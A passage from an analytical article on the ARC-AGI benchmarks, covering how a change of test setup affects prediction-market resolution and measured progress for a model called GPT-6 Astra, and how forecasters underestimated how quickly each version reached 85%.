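The problem does not affect the two markets on 50%, because Astra passed that mark with both setups. It does affect the market on human scores, because the rules leave the evaluation to the test's creators. They have published scores of 100% with one setup and 70.3% with the other. In September, when Astra's best score was still slightly below 100%, ARC Prize also wrote that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency.

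Read literally, the question should resolve "yes", because the rules require only that one model reach the baseline and don't specify a setup. But several traders had bet on the assumption that ARC Prize didn't allow special software, which was true in the spring. A trader who gave a 16% chance at that time may have been estimating the chance that a model would score 100% with the standard setup, which no model has come close to doing.

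The choice of setup also changes how fast progress appears. ARC Prize's results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, in which OpenAI's score rises from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September. With the standard setup both times, it rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very fast. More than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of setup.

### Whether forecasters adjusted after o3

Each version of the test has taken less time to solve than the one before, if solving means that some AI system scores 85%.

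| Version | Launch | First score of 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20 December 2024 | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | By 9 June 2026 | At most 14.5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 25 March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | About 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 25 March 2026 | Not by 4 December 2026 | More than 8 months |

The table exaggerates the acceleration somewhat. ARC-AGI-1 attracted little effort for most of its five years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores for their new models, so the later versions had the attention of well-funded teams from the start. With the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 may also last about as long as ARC-AGI-2 did.

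Forecasters were slow to adjust. In the table below, the wait for ARC-AGI-2 is based on the test's lifespan, taken here to mean the time until a model scores 85%. The ARC-AGI-3 median comes from spreading Manifold's probabilities evenly between dates.

| Forecast | Median wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1, Metaculus, July 2024 | 23 months | 5 months |
| Lifespan of ARC-AGI-2, estimate at launch, March 2025 | 24 months | At most 14.5 months |
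| 50% on ARC-AGI-3, Manifold, mid-June 2026 | 6 months | Under 3 months |

Three months after o3, the expected wait for ARC-AGI-2 was almost the same as the four people on Metaculus had expected for ARC-AGI-1. The new estimate was bolder in that it implied about twice the rate of progress, since models were starting almost from zero on ARC-AGI-2, while the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was around 40% in July 2024. But the wait for ARC-AGI-1 had lasted only five months, until o3-preview, and that was a good reason to consider a wait of a year or less quite likely for ARC-AGI-2.

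By June 2026, forecasters expected much shorter waits. Traders thought it more likely than not that a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 within about nine months of the benchmark's launch, even though the best models had recently been scoring below 1%. A 50% target is easier than 85%, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that traders had learned from ARC-AGI-2. They still underestimated the pace of progress, though the three forecasts came from different groups of people, two of them tiny.

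After GPT-6 Astra's result, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his date for general intelligence, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was also roughly twice as fast as expected, if we compare the estimated 24 months with the 11 months a model took to reach 84.6%.

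He had written in December 2024 that general intelligence will be here when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the time it takes to build a new test matters too. ARC Prize worked mainly on ARC-AGI-3 for more than nine months before the launch, and OpenAI's model passed 85% with the adapted setup a little over five months after it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.
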